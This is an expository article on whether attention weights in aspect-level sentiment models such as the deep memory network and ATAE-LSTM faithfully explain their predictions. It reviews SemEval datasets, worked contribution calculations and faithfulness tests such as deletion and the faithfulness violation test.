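# Attention weights as explanations in aspect-level sentiment models, and how to test whether they are faithful

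## Aspect-level sentiment and what a faithful explanation is

Aspect-level sentiment analysis predicts the opinion a text expresses about one thing it mentions, such as the service in a restaurant review or the battery in a laptop review. Ordinary sentiment analysis gives the whole text a single label, so it cannot record different opinions about different aspects. Tang, Qin and Liu (2016), in *Aspect Level Sentiment Classification with Deep Memory Network*, give the example "great food but the service was dreadful!", which is positive about the food and negative about the service.

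Many models for this task compute attention weights, which are non-negative numbers, one for each word position, that sum to one. The model uses them to take a weighted average of its word vectors. A large weight on "dreadful" seems to explain why the model labeled the service negative, and researchers have often shown the weights next to a prediction as an explanation of it. Whether the weights do explain the prediction depends on how the model computes a label from the words and on what an explanation is required to do.

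### The task and the review datasets

A model for this task takes two inputs, a text and an aspect, and returns a polarity (positive, negative or neutral). To get both opinions from the sentence about the food and the service, we run the model twice, changing only the aspect. If it answers correctly both times, it must be using the aspect to treat the same words differently.

Most of the research uses data from SemEval, a series of competitions in language processing. In *SemEval-2014 Task 4* (Pontiki, Papageorgiou and colleagues, 2014), annotators marked aspect terms, which are words in the review such as "waiter" or "hard disk". For restaurant reviews, they also assigned aspect categories from a fixed list: food, service, price, ambience, and a class for everything else. A review can be about a category without naming it, as "delicious but expensive" is about food and price.

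The annotators could also choose a fourth label, conflict, for an aspect that drew both praise and criticism. Such cases were rare (14 of the 1,134 aspect terms in the restaurant test set). Tang and colleagues left them out, and later work has commonly done the same.

*SemEval-2016 Task 5* (Pontiki, Galanis and colleagues, 2016) expanded the data to eight languages and seven domains. It replaced the simple categories with entity-attribute pairs, such as food and quality. It also gave the neutral label a different meaning from the one it had in 2014.

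| English data | Training sentences | Test sentences | Form of the aspect | Meaning of "neutral" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 restaurants | 3,041 | 800 | term or category | no sentiment expressed |
| 2014 laptops | 3,045 | 800 | term | no sentiment expressed |
| 2016 restaurants | 2,000 | 676 | entity and attribute | mildly positive or mildly negative |
| 2016 laptops | 2,500 | 808 | entity and attribute | mildly positive or mildly negative |

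Positive labels are so common in the SemEval 2014 test sets that, with the conflict cases removed, a rule that always answers "positive" scores 65.0% for restaurants and 53.5% for laptops. An accuracy of 80% is therefore less impressive than it sounds. The SemEval sets are still the standard benchmarks, but Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026), in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, describe them as comparatively simple settings that often inflate estimates of performance. Newer versions of the task also require the model to find the aspects itself, and Donhauser and colleagues tested systems including the large language models LLaMA and Gemma on these versions.

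Neither competition asked annotators to mark the opinion words, which express the sentiment towards an aspect. The data therefore included labels for checking a model's predictions but not its explanations. In 2018, Kaljahi and Foster marked the opinion words in the English reviews from the 2016 competition. *Investigating the Saliency of Sentiment Expressions in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Wagner and Foster, 2023) used these annotations to study explanations.

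### From words to a polarity

Networks compute with numbers, so a model first replaces each word with a word embedding, a fixed list of numbers learned from large amounts of text. Words that occur in similar contexts have similar embeddings. Tang and colleagues used embeddings of 300 numbers. At this stage, "great" has the same embedding whether it describes the food or the service.

A recurrent encoder adds the context. Before transformers, this was usually a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes the sentence one word at a time and updates a vector at each step. The vector at a given word is the hidden state of that position. The hidden state at "dreadful" therefore also contains some information about the earlier words "great food". If a second LSTM runs backwards from the end of the sentence, each position also has some information about the words that follow it.

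BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a transformer, a type of network that processes all positions in a text at once. In each layer, every position's vector takes in information from every other position, and a stack of these layers produces the hidden states. Google trained BERT on general text by having it fill in missing words, and researchers then train it further on labelled reviews. Wagner and Foster specify the aspect by putting a question about it before the review, such as one asking what the writer thinks of the quality of the food.

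Whatever the encoder, the last step computes one score for each polarity and uses the softmax function to turn the scores into probabilities. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the probabilities are all greater than zero and sum to one. With scores of 2 for positive, 1 for neutral and 0 for negative, the probability of positive is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1) + exp(0)), or about 0.67. Attention weights usually come from the same function, with one score per word.

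### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that earlier work had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces a human reader, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction.

They illustrate the gap with an imaginary system that colours the words of a text by importance. When the model's answer is correct, the system highlights random content words, and when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users would do better at their task because they would learn to trust the answers that come with sensible-looking highlights. The explanations for correct answers would look plausible, but they would contain nothing about what the model did, since the highlighted words are random. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that user performance is no evidence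 of faithfulness.

An explanation can also be implausible but faithful. Tang and colleagues printed the attention weights of a model that computes attention five times over the sentence about the food and the service. When asked about the food, the model gave "dreadful" a weight of 0.43 and "great" a weight of 0.20 in the last round, and it wrongly predicted negative. These weights are absurd as a reason for disliking the food, but they may faithfully explain the mistake. If they do, they are what a developer would want to see. A second version of the model, which also used each word's distance from the aspect, gave "great" 0.32 and "dreadful" 0.19 and predicted positive. Tang and colleagues connected the corrected label with the shifted weights. That is a natural reading, but the comparison is between two different models and doesn't show what either would have predicted with other weights.

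Explanations that are plausible but unfaithful are the ones to worry about. Jacovi and Goldberg mention a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021) add in their survey, *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing*, that an unfaithful explanation can hide the biases a model relies on. The stakes are lower with restaurant reviews, but a developer who trusts an unfaithful explanation will still fix the wrong thing.

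### Why nobody can simply look

Faithfulness is hard to establish, even though researchers can print out every number inside a network. The smaller version of BERT has about 110 million parameters, and no agreed procedure turns them into a statement such as "the model used 'great' for the food". Jacovi and Goldberg ask what a model's reasoning process is and how one would compare two of them. Sun's thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats the decision process as something that researchers cannot observe directly and must study through proxies. Different proxies may capture different sides of faithfulness.

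Asking people to rate explanations does not test faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation, and that people's ratings measure plausibility instead. The same objection applies to scoring an explanation against words that human annotators marked. When a model's prediction is wrong, a faithful explanation should look wrong too, as the weights on "dreadful" did.

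Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that models said to be interpretable by design must pass the same tests as explanation methods applied from outside the model. Attention was the leading example of such a design. Researchers had treated it as a built-in explanation, but later experiments cast doubt on that.

They do not expect any explanation to be faithful in every case. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes, so it loses information, and a determined search will always find inputs where the two disagree. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks, and on which inputs. For aspect-level models, this suggests separating reviews with a single opinion from reviews with two opposing opinions.

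### What the aspect adds

An explanation of whole-text sentiment has to identify the words that decided the label, and an explanation of aspect-level sentiment also has to show that the model used those words for this aspect and not for another. Wagner and Foster discuss the sentence "Great food and the prices are very reasonable". A model could label the food positive because of "very reasonable", which describes the prices. The label would be right, and an explanation that highlighted "great" would seem right to readers but misdescribe how the model chose the label.

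On the standard test sets, a correct label is weak evidence that a model used the right opinion words, because a model can often get the label right without knowing the aspect. *Tasty Burgers, Soggy Fries* (Xing, Jin and colleagues, 2020) reports that all the aspects in a sentence share one sentiment in 83.9% of the laptop cases and 79.6% of the restaurant cases in the 2014 test data. A BERT model trained on the sentences alone scored 73.0% on laptops and 80.6% on restaurants. A BERT model that also received the aspect scored 77.6% and 83.0%, an improvement of only 4.6 and 2.4 points.

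The best model that Xing and colleagues tested was much less accurate when the target aspect's sentiment differed from that of every other aspect in the sentence. Its accuracy fell from 78.5% to 59.3% on laptops and from 86.7% to 63.9% on restaurants. There are only 59 such laptop cases and 122 restaurant cases, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a drop of around twenty points in both domains is hard to attribute to chance.

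Wagner and Foster studied the same question by hiding words. Their BERT classifier reached 84.6% accuracy on the 2016 data when given full sentences. When they trained and tested a classifier with only the opinion words for the aspect in question visible, accuracy rose to 90.1%. It was about 87% when the opinion words for the other aspects were visible too. They infer that the full-sentence classifier does not rely only on the relevant opinion words and also picks up sentiment about other aspects. The inference is indirect, because they trained a new classifier for each condition, but it fits what Xing and colleagues found.

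A faithful explanation may also have to include words that carry no opinion. To classify the sentiment toward the service, a model needs some way to connect "dreadful" with "service" and to exclude "great", and the words "service" and "but" could both matter for that. Wagner and Foster used two saliency methods, which score each input word by its importance to a prediction. Among the high-scoring words that annotators had not marked as opinion words, they found many aspect words such as "food" and "service", along with "but" and "and". Including these words could lower an explanation's score against the human annotation while making it more faithful.

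### Three kinds of test

Since nobody can hold an explanation up against the reasoning itself, researchers work out something observable that ought to follow if the explanation were faithful, and check that. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind such checks:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
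- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent.

They do not claim that any of these assumptions holds, and counterexamples are easy to find. Two models might both label the food positive, one because of the word "great" and the other because it labels all food positive. The two words in "not good" do not contribute independently to the sentiment. A failed test therefore counts against an explanation only to the extent that one accepts the assumption behind the test.

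One kind of test compares attention weights with other importance scores. For example, one could remove each word in turn, record how much the output changes, and check whether these changes rank the words in the same order as the attention weights do. If attention ranks "great" highest for the food aspect and removal ranks "food" highest, the two methods measure different quantities. The comparison alone does not show which of them, if either, describes the model.

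Deletion goes further by using the explanation to change the input. The tester removes the words that the explanation ranks highest and expects the prediction to weaken, or keeps only those words and expects the prediction to hold. But the prediction may also change because the new input is strange. Without "great", the example becomes "food but the service was dreadful!", which a reviewer would not write. Sun lists this problem and the loss of useful context among the limits of deletion, and treats such tests as specific diagnostics to use alongside other evidence.

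In a counterfactual test, the experimenter changes one thing and predicts the effect. The experimenter can change the attention weights and keep the text fixed. If the weights drive the prediction for the food, moving weight from "great" to "dreadful" should push that prediction towards negative. The experimenter can also change the review. Xing and colleagues wrote a program that turns "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries" into "Terrible burgers, but crispy fries", which should flip the label for the burgers but not the label for the fries. In the explanations, "terrible" should become the reason for the burgers and "crispy" should remain the reason for the fries. Xing and colleagues checked only the labels, and a model can get both right even when the words highlighted for the burgers had little effect on its prediction.

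## How aspect-level models compute attention and how it is read as a reason

Later papers on aspect-level sentiment often compared their models with the deep memory network and ATAE-LSTM, both from 2016. Both give every word a score, turn the scores into attention weights with softmax, and predict the polarity from a weighted sum. The memory network sums word embeddings, which stay the same for a given word in every sentence, while ATAE-LSTM sums hidden states, which also contain information about neighboring words.

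### The deep memory network

Tang and colleagues objected that an LSTM treats every context word with the same operation and gives no explicit sign of which ones matter for an aspect. Their network keeps the embeddings of all the words except the aspect in a list, called the memory, and scores each one against the aspect:

g_i = tanh(W_att [m_i ; v_aspect] + b_att)

Here m_i is the embedding of context word i, and v_aspect is the embedding of the aspect (or the average embedding, for an aspect of several words such as "battery life"). The semicolon joins the two lists of 300 numbers into one list of 600. W_att holds 600 learned numbers, which the network multiplies with the joined list and adds up, and b_att is one more learned number. The function tanh squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1. Softmax then turns the scores into weights, and the network adds up the embeddings in proportion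 to them:

α_i = exp(g_i) / Σ_j exp(g_j)

vec = Σ_i α_i m_i

These steps make up one hop. For the next hop, the network adds vec to a transformed copy of the aspect vector and uses the sum in place of v_aspect in the scoring formula. Tang and colleagues tried one to nine hops, with the same learned numbers in each. The output of the last hop goes to a softmax classifier. Training adjusts all the learned numbers together to make the correct polarity more probable.

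The tanh limits how concentrated the weights can be. No score can exceed another by more than 2, so no weight can be more than exp(2), or about 7.4, times another. "Great food but the service was dreadful!" has seven context words for either aspect, counting the exclamation mark, so no word can have a weight above about 0.55. With 20 context words the maximum is about 0.28, so a weight of 0.25 is close to the maximum there but unremarkable in the shorter sentence.

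The formula also prevents the aspect from changing how the model ranks words by attention. Half of W_att applies to the context word and the other half to the aspect, so the aspect adds the same amount to every word's score before the tanh. Since tanh and softmax both preserve order, a word that gets more attention than another for "food" also gets more for "service". Further hops change the amount added but not the ranking.

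The weights Tang and colleagues published for this sentence fit the pattern. The table gives them at the fifth hop, first with the formula above (content attention) and then with an adjustment for location.

| Word | Service, content only | Food, content only | Service, with location | Food, with location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| food | 0.06 | (aspect) | 0.07 | (aspect) |
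| but | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| the | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| service | (aspect) | 0.06 | (aspect) | 0.09 |
| was | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| dreadful | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| ! | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Prediction | negative (right) | negative (wrong) | negative (right) | positive (right) |

Both content-only columns rank the words in the same order: "dreadful", "great", "but" and then the exclamation mark. Because content attention used this order for both aspects, it put the right word first for the service and the wrong word first for the food. Tang and colleagues suspected that the missing location information caused the error, and the formula supports that explanation, but only for the weights.

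The location version multiplies each embedding by 1 − l_i/n before scoring it, where l_i is the word's distance from the aspect and n is the length of the sentence. For the food, the factor is 7/8 for "great", one word away, and 3/8 for "dreadful", five words away. For the service, it is 4/8 for "great" and 6/8 for "dreadful". The memory now depends on the aspect, so the ranking of the words by attention weight can too.

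The same factors shrink the embeddings being summed. For the food, the sum includes 0.32 × 7/8, or 0.28, of the original embedding of "great" and 0.19 × 3/8, or 0.07, of the original embedding of "dreadful". The printed weight for "great" is less than twice the weight for "dreadful", but the network used about four times as much of its embedding.

### ATAE-LSTM

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Attention-based LSTM for Aspect-level Sentiment Classification*, use the aspect at two points. Their model joins an aspect vector of 300 learned numbers to the embedding of every word before the LSTM processes the sentence, so the hidden states for "food" differ from those for "service". It then joins the aspect vector to the hidden states to compute attention:

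M = tanh([W_h H ; W_v v_a ⊗ e_N])

α = softmax(wᵀ M)

r = H αᵀ

h* = tanh(W_p r + W_x h_N)

The columns of H are the hidden states h_1 to h_N of a sentence with N words. The aspect vector is v_a, and "⊗ e_N" means that the model repeats the transformed aspect vector N times, once under each hidden state. The model learns w and all the matrices marked W. The list α contains the attention weights, r is the weighted sum of the hidden states, and h* goes to the classifier. The last hidden state, h_N, also enters h* without passing through the attention weights. Wang and colleagues found that this worked better, but *Learning to Attend via Word-Aspect Associative Fusion for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Tay, Luu and Hui, 2018) reports little influence on accuracy.

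For a single word, the attention score works out as

score_i = w_1 · tanh(W_h h_i) + w_2 · tanh(W_v v_a)

where w_1 and w_2 are the two parts of w. The term with the aspect vector is the same for every word, and softmax cancels anything that is the same for every word. (Adding 1 to each score multiplies each exponential by e, and the division removes that factor.) In the printed equations, then, joining the aspect to the hidden states has no effect on the weights. If a heatmap for the food differs from one for the service, the difference must come from the hidden states, where the LSTM has already combined the aspect with the words.

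Wang and colleagues also tested AT-LSTM, which uses the aspect only in the attention formula. By the same algebra, it must give every aspect of a sentence the same label, as a plain LSTM does. Yet it scored 83.1% on restaurant categories, against 82.0% for the plain LSTM. Either the code differed from the equations, or attention helped for some reason other than weighting words differently for each aspect.

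### From weights to reasons

The papers that introduced these models quickly went from reporting attention weights to making claims about what caused the predictions. In the first hop for the aspect "service", "great", "but" and "dreadful" each have a weight of 0.20, and Tang and colleagues write that the three words contribute equally. For the aspect "food", they attribute the wrong prediction to the larger weight on "dreadful".

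Wang and colleagues introduce their heatmaps as a way to analyze "which words decide the sentiment polarity of the sentence". They color each word by its weight in α without establishing that the weights measure what decides the polarity. One heatmap, for the aspect "food", shows a sentence that describes a fajita as "tasteless and burned" and a mole sauce as "way too sweet". The dark words include "tasteless" and "too sweet", and they conclude that attention can detect several keywords at once.

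In *Effective Attention Modeling for Aspect-Level Sentiment Classification*, He, Lee and colleagues (2018) interpret a weight as "the probability that w_i is the right word to focus on" when inferring the polarity. The weights have the form of probabilities, since they are positive and sum to one, but nobody had marked the right word in the training data. The sentiment part of the training objective rewards only the correct polarity, so a network that predicted it with a weight of 0.9 on "the" would not be penalized.

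Researchers still read attention weights as reasons. *BanglaSentNet* (2025), which classifies Bangla product reviews, presents its weights as confirmation that the model attends to relevant words in line with human intuition. In its example for positive opinions of the service, the largest weight (0.250) is on a word that the paper translates as "rate/price", ahead of "trustworthy" at 0.233. The paper counts this as sensitivity to good service, although price is a separate aspect in its data. This interpretation is hard to prove wrong if even a top weight on a word about another aspect counts as support.

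*OTESGN* (2025) uses a heatmap of one tweet about Sarah Palin in the same way. The largest weights include 0.22 on "disinformation" and 0.15 on "belittling", which the paper interprets as the model focusing on the relevant expressions. It also reports that when one attention component is set to be sharper, more weight goes to the opinion words but also to colons and full stops.

### Heatmaps as evidence

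A heatmap accurately records the weights that one trained network computed for one sentence. It can show that a pattern is possible, and a surprising pattern can suggest where to look for a fault, as the weights for the food did. It cannot show how common the pattern is, and the way researchers choose their examples makes this worse. Wang and colleagues picked typical test sentences that a plain LSTM misclassified. Two of the examples chosen by He and colleagues are sentences that an older model got wrong and their own got right. Neither selection shows how often sensible weights accompany a wrong label or odd weights accompany a correct one.

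Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, describe the general problem. Researchers who show an example assume that the method represents the model faithfully and that the example is representative, often without checking either. A vivid picture can give a strong feeling of understanding even if it is unfaithful, and inspecting pictures by eye can lead to cherry-picking, intended or not. Leavitt and Morcos still value intuition as a source of hypotheses, provided researchers then test them.

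One example can settle little about whether ATAE-LSTM tells aspects apart. Wang and colleagues used a sentence about decent appetizers and slow service to illustrate that the model can distinguish the two aspects. Tay and colleagues trained their own version of ATAE-LSTM and used almost the same sentence to illustrate the opposite. With the appetizers as the aspect, "okay" and "slow" got nearly equal weight. They explained the better heatmap of the model they proposed by saying it had learned that appetizers cannot be slow. That is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it, for instance with other pairs of aspects and adjectives.

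An untrained network would be a useful control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that several kinds of interpretability method can produce plausible-looking explanations for networks with random parameters. It does not list attention heatmaps, but the same check applies to them. If a network with random parameters also produced a dark patch on "dreadful", the patch would not be evidence of learning. Neither Tang and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues published such a comparison.

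*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) repeats the criticism that attention heatmaps often serve as descriptive aids and not as testable claims. It argues that a testable claim must predict the effect of an intervention and have clear criteria for success or failure. "The model focused on 'dreadful'" does neither, but it could be replaced with a testable prediction such as "moving half the weight from 'dreadful' to 'great' will make the label for the food positive."

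### Whether the models needed attention

Accuracy is less selective evidence because it covers the whole test set. If models needed attention to find the right opinion words, those without it should be clearly less accurate. The table compares models with and without attention on the SemEval 2014 data. *Effective LSTMs for Target-Dependent Sentiment Classification* (Tang, Qin and colleagues, 2015) introduced TDLSTM, which runs one LSTM from each end of the sentence up to the aspect and joins their final hidden states.

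| Source and models | Test data | Without attention | With attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: AE-LSTM, ATAE-LSTM | restaurant categories | 82.5% | 84.0% |
| same models | restaurant terms | 76.6% | 77.2% |
| same models | laptop terms | 68.9% | 68.7% |
| Tang and colleagues: TDLSTM | restaurant terms | 75.63% | 74.31% |
| same model | laptop terms | 68.13% | 66.24% |
| Tang and colleagues: plain average, one-hop memory network | restaurant terms | 71.33% | 76.10% |
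| same models | laptop terms | 61.22% | 67.66% |
| He and colleagues: LSTM | restaurant terms | 75.23% | 76.83% |
| same model | laptop terms | 66.79% | 68.07% |

AE-LSTM is ATAE-LSTM without attention. It joins the aspect vector to the word inputs and classifies from the LSTM alone. Adding attention raised accuracy by 1.5 points on restaurant categories, or about 15 of 973 test cases, and did not raise it on laptops. AE-LSTM must get all its information about the aspect and the opinion words through the LSTM. ATAE-LSTM contains the same kind of LSTM, so it could get that information the same way, whatever its attention weights are.

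The large gain in the table is for the memory network, which beat a plain average of the embeddings by 6.4 points on laptops. Tang and colleagues conclude that weighting all words equally does not work well. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the weights, since the memory network also transforms the aspect vector and the plain average does not. A large effect still makes sense, because each embedding represents one word without its context, so the network relies mainly on the weights to emphasize "dreadful" over "the".

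Attention lowered accuracy in TDLSTM. Tang and colleagues explain that each hidden state encodes the sequence of words up to its position, so attention weights mixtures of words rather than individual words. In the same group's earlier experiment on Twitter data, attention also lowered accuracy, from 70.8% to around 65%. Attention did improve the LSTM that He and colleagues tested, by 1.3 to 1.6 points. But their version without attention averages the hidden states and never receives the aspect, so some of the gain may come from adding the aspect rather than from the weighting.

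Differences of one or two points can also arise by chance. Moore and Rayson (2018), in *Bringing replication and reproduction together with generalisability in NLP*, trained a plain LSTM on Twitter data thirty times, changing only the random seed. Its best macro-F1, which weights the three polarities equally, was 64.3, and its average was 60.7. Tang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues each reported single scores without a measure of spread, while He and colleagues averaged five runs.

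Attempts to reproduce ATAE-LSTM have found a smaller advantage over a plain LSTM than first reported. Tay and colleagues could not match the published results and found the two roughly level (75.6% against 74.9%, averaged over eight test settings). In *Earlier Attention?*, Xing, Liao and colleagues (2019) trained the models under identical settings on restaurant categories and got 82.1% for ATAE-LSTM and 81.7% for a plain LSTM. A new LSTM without an attention layer, which used the aspect to control what it kept from each word, reached 83.5%.

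More recent models start from BERT, which already has attention in every layer, so it is unclear whether another attention layer for the aspect helps. *OTESGN* reports 87.2% on restaurants and 82.9% on laptops, against 86.0% and 79.9% for BERT alone. But it also adds grammatical structure and an extra training objective, so the gain can't be attributed to attention alone.

Choosing words to suit the aspect should matter most in sentences with opposing opinions, such as the one about the appetizers and the slow service that Wang and colleagues chose as a success. Mukherjee, Shetty and colleagues (2021), in *Reproducibility, Replicability and Beyond*, tested ATAE-LSTM separately on sentences whose aspects have different polarities. Its accuracy fell from 73.3% to 52.4% on restaurants and from 58.6% to 33.5% on laptops. Of the 101 laptop cases, 46 are neutral, so always answering "neutral" would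 have scored 45.5%. Part of the failure may be due to their implementation, whose overall accuracy on laptops was about eight points below the published figure even under the more favorable of their two procedures.

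## Why a large attention weight need not mean a large contribution

An attention weight determines how much of a word's vector goes into the weighted sum. The word's effect on the prediction also depends on the vector itself and on what the classifier does with the sum. In the simplest aspect-level model, we can calculate each word's effect exactly, and a word with a large weight can have a small effect.

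### The contribution of one word

Take the deep memory network with a single hop and a linear classifier. The classifier has one learned vector w_c for each polarity c. Its score for that polarity is the dot product of w_c with the weighted sum (multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results). The score then splits into one term per word:

score_c = w_c · vec = w_c · Σ_i α_i m_i = Σ_i α_i (w_c · m_i)

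The contribution of word i to polarity c is α_i (w_c · m_i), where α_i is the attention weight and w_c · m_i is a word score that can be positive, negative or zero. *Understanding Attention for Text Classification* (Sun and Lu, 2020) derives the same formula for labeling whole texts. A word has only one attention weight but a separate contribution to each polarity, so "dreadful" can raise the score for negative and lower the score for positive through the same weight.

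For example, suppose the classifier chooses only between positive and negative, as Sun and Lu's does. It then needs only one class vector, and a total above zero means positive. The weights below are those Tang and colleagues published for the aspect "food" with location attention, treated here as if they came from a single hop. The word scores are invented.

| Word | Published weight | Invented word score | Contribution |
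|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.32 | 2.0 | +0.640 |
| dreadful | 0.19 | −3.0 | −0.570 |
| but | 0.15 | 0.1 | +0.015 |
| ! | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| service | 0.09 | −0.5 | −0.045 |
| was | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | | +0.040 |

The contributions of "great" and "dreadful" nearly cancel, although "great" has a much larger weight. "But" has more weight than "service", yet its contribution is only a third as large in magnitude. The contributions add up to 0.04, which corresponds to a probability of 0.51 for positive. A heatmap of these weights would suggest a clearly positive prediction based on "great", when the prediction is close to a tie.

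The weights still affect the label. With equal weights, the total would be −0.20 and the label would be negative. Moving just 0.01 of weight from "great" to "dreadful" would also make it negative. But a heatmap shows only the weights, which are one of the two factors in each word's contribution.

A contribution also differs from a leave-one-out score, which is the change in output when one word is removed. Without "great", softmax would redistribute that word's weight among the remaining words, and the total would drop by 0.92 instead of 0.64.

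*When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) compared attention with measured contribution in a system that detects fake speech. The correlation between them was +0.62 in one setting and −0.28 in the other, where it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. In the second setting, one set of handcrafted cues consistently received attention, but removing it lowered the error rate. The paper attributes the size of a contribution to the classifier applied to the combined vector, which corresponds to w_c in the formula.

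### The length of the vectors

The dot product of two vectors is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. If two words have the same attention weight and angle, the one with the longer vector contributes more. In the memory network, the location factors shrank the embedding of "dreadful" for the aspect "food", which reduced the word's contribution.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured it in BERT. Each of BERT's 12 layers runs 12 attention computations, called heads, in parallel. A head first transforms each input vector x_j into f(x_j), then adds up the results:

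y_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j)

Here α_ij is the weight that position i gives to position j. The norm-based analysis replaces this weight with the norm, or length, of the whole term, ‖α_ij f(x_j)‖. The analysis used 992 Wikipedia passages and BERT as Google had trained it, without further training on a task such as sentiment.

The length of f(x) typically varied between 0.78 and 1.22 times its average, and much more in some heads. BERT's input format adds markers at the start and after each passage. These markers, along with commas and periods, received very large weights but had short vectors, so they added little to the output. For the separator after each passage, weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69. Kobayashi and colleagues connect this to an earlier finding that changing the weights on the separator did not affect BERT's predictions of missing words.

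For all other tokens the correlation was only −0.06. A heatmap over opinion words is therefore unlikely to rank them in reverse order for this reason, but the weights omit vector length, which varies independently of them. Rarer words had longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), while their weights showed almost no relation to frequency (0.06). BERT seems to reduce the contribution of common words by shortening their vectors, not by giving them less attention.

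Kobayashi and colleagues also used a translation model to match German words with their English counterparts. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with norms. Because the error was measured against human alignments, this improvement is evidence that the norms are more plausible, in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, and only indirectly that they are more faithful.

### The direction of the vectors

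A length is never negative, so norm-based analysis cannot show whether a word supports or opposes the label. In the worked example, it could correctly rank "great" and "dreadful" as the two most important words without showing that they have opposite effects on the label.

Training tends to give large attention weights to both positive and negative words. Sun and Lu studied how each training step changes a model that computes attention directly over word embeddings. They found that words that occur mostly with one label tend to gain attention, whichever label it is, while words that occur evenly with both do not. In their experiments on movie reviews and newsgroup posts, positive and negative words had word scores with opposite signs, but both generally had higher attention scores than neutral words. In such a model, a large weight indicates that a word is strongly associated with a label,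 but not which label.

In another experiment by Sun and Lu, the model's predictions depended almost entirely on the word scores. Sun and Lu divide the attention scores by a constant before applying softmax, and a large constant makes the weights almost equal. Raising it from 10 to 100 on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of movie-review sentences, left positive words with lower attention scores than neutral ones. Accuracy barely changed (82.2% and 81.2%), because the word scores grew larger and the model could classify from roughly their plain average. A heatmap of that model's attention weights would be nearly blank and slightly misleading, even though its opinion words would contribute a lot to the prediction.

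Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, add direction to norm-based analysis for transformers:

c_ij = α_ij × (‖v_j‖ / ‖o_i‖) × cos(o_i, v_j)

Here v_j is the transformed vector of position j, and o_i is the output of the attention layer at position i. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Like attention weights, these contribution weights sum to one, but they can be negative.

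In the language model Llama-3.1-8B, attention weights alone accounted for 45% of the variance in c_ij, excluding the first position in each text. Multiplying the weights by the relative length raised this to 58%, while multiplying them by the cosine instead raised it to 83%. Because c_ij is defined as the product of all three factors, these figures compare how much each factor helps account for its variance and do not test whether c_ij is the right measure.

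Cunningham and Muça Cirone removed the vectors of highly ranked positions in four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and recorded how much worse the models predicted text. Contribution weights identified the important positions best, and raw attention did worst of the four measures. They ranked positions by the absolute size of c_ij, so the experiment supports including direction but does not test the sign. The sign also does not indicate sentiment, because a negative c_ij means that a position opposes the output of one layer, which may have little to do with the final label.

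### The faithfulness violation test

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, test the sign directly. Their procedure needs a trained model, an input and an explanation that gives each word x_i a number e_i:

1. Record the predicted label and the model's confidence in it.
2. Find the word x* whose number e* is largest when signs are ignored.
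3. Remove x* and compute ΔC, the original confidence in that label minus the new confidence.
4. Count a violation if e* and ΔC have opposite signs.

Attention weights are never negative, so for raw attention a violation means that removing the most heavily weighted word made the model more confident. In the worked example, removing "great" lowers the probability of positive from 0.51 to 0.29, so the weights pass the test.

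Attention weights would fail as an explanation for a review in which "great", "fresh" and "generous" each had a weight of 0.2 and a word score of 2.0, while "dreadful" had a weight of 0.3 and a score of −3.0. The weighted scores sum to +0.3, so the label is positive, but the word with the largest weight opposes it. Removing "dreadful" and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 would raise the probability of positive from 0.57 to 0.85.

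Liu and colleagues ran the test on nine datasets from six tasks: sentiment analysis, topic classification, paraphrase detection, inference between sentences, question answering, and answering questions about images. They removed words in three ways (deleting them, setting their attention to zero, or replacing them with a mask) and averaged the results. They used eight models, six with a simple attention layer and two transformers.

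The table shows the share of inputs with a violation for each of the nine explanation methods and for random scores. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one number in the network increases slightly.

| Explanation method | Simple attention models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Raw attention | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Attention × vector length | 24.4% | 42.3% |
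| Attention × gradient | 6.9% | 28.7% |
| Input × gradient | 12.1% | 50.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 9.5% | 41.9% |
| Partial layer-wise relevance propagation | not applicable | 46.1% |
| Attention rollout | not applicable | 43.4% |
| Transformer attention attribution | not applicable | 26.5% |
| Generic attention attribution | not applicable | 21.2% |

In the simple models, the word with the most attention worked against the predicted label almost a third of the time. In the transformers, raw attention was hardly better than random scores. But both transformers answer questions about images, so their results are weak evidence about text classifiers.

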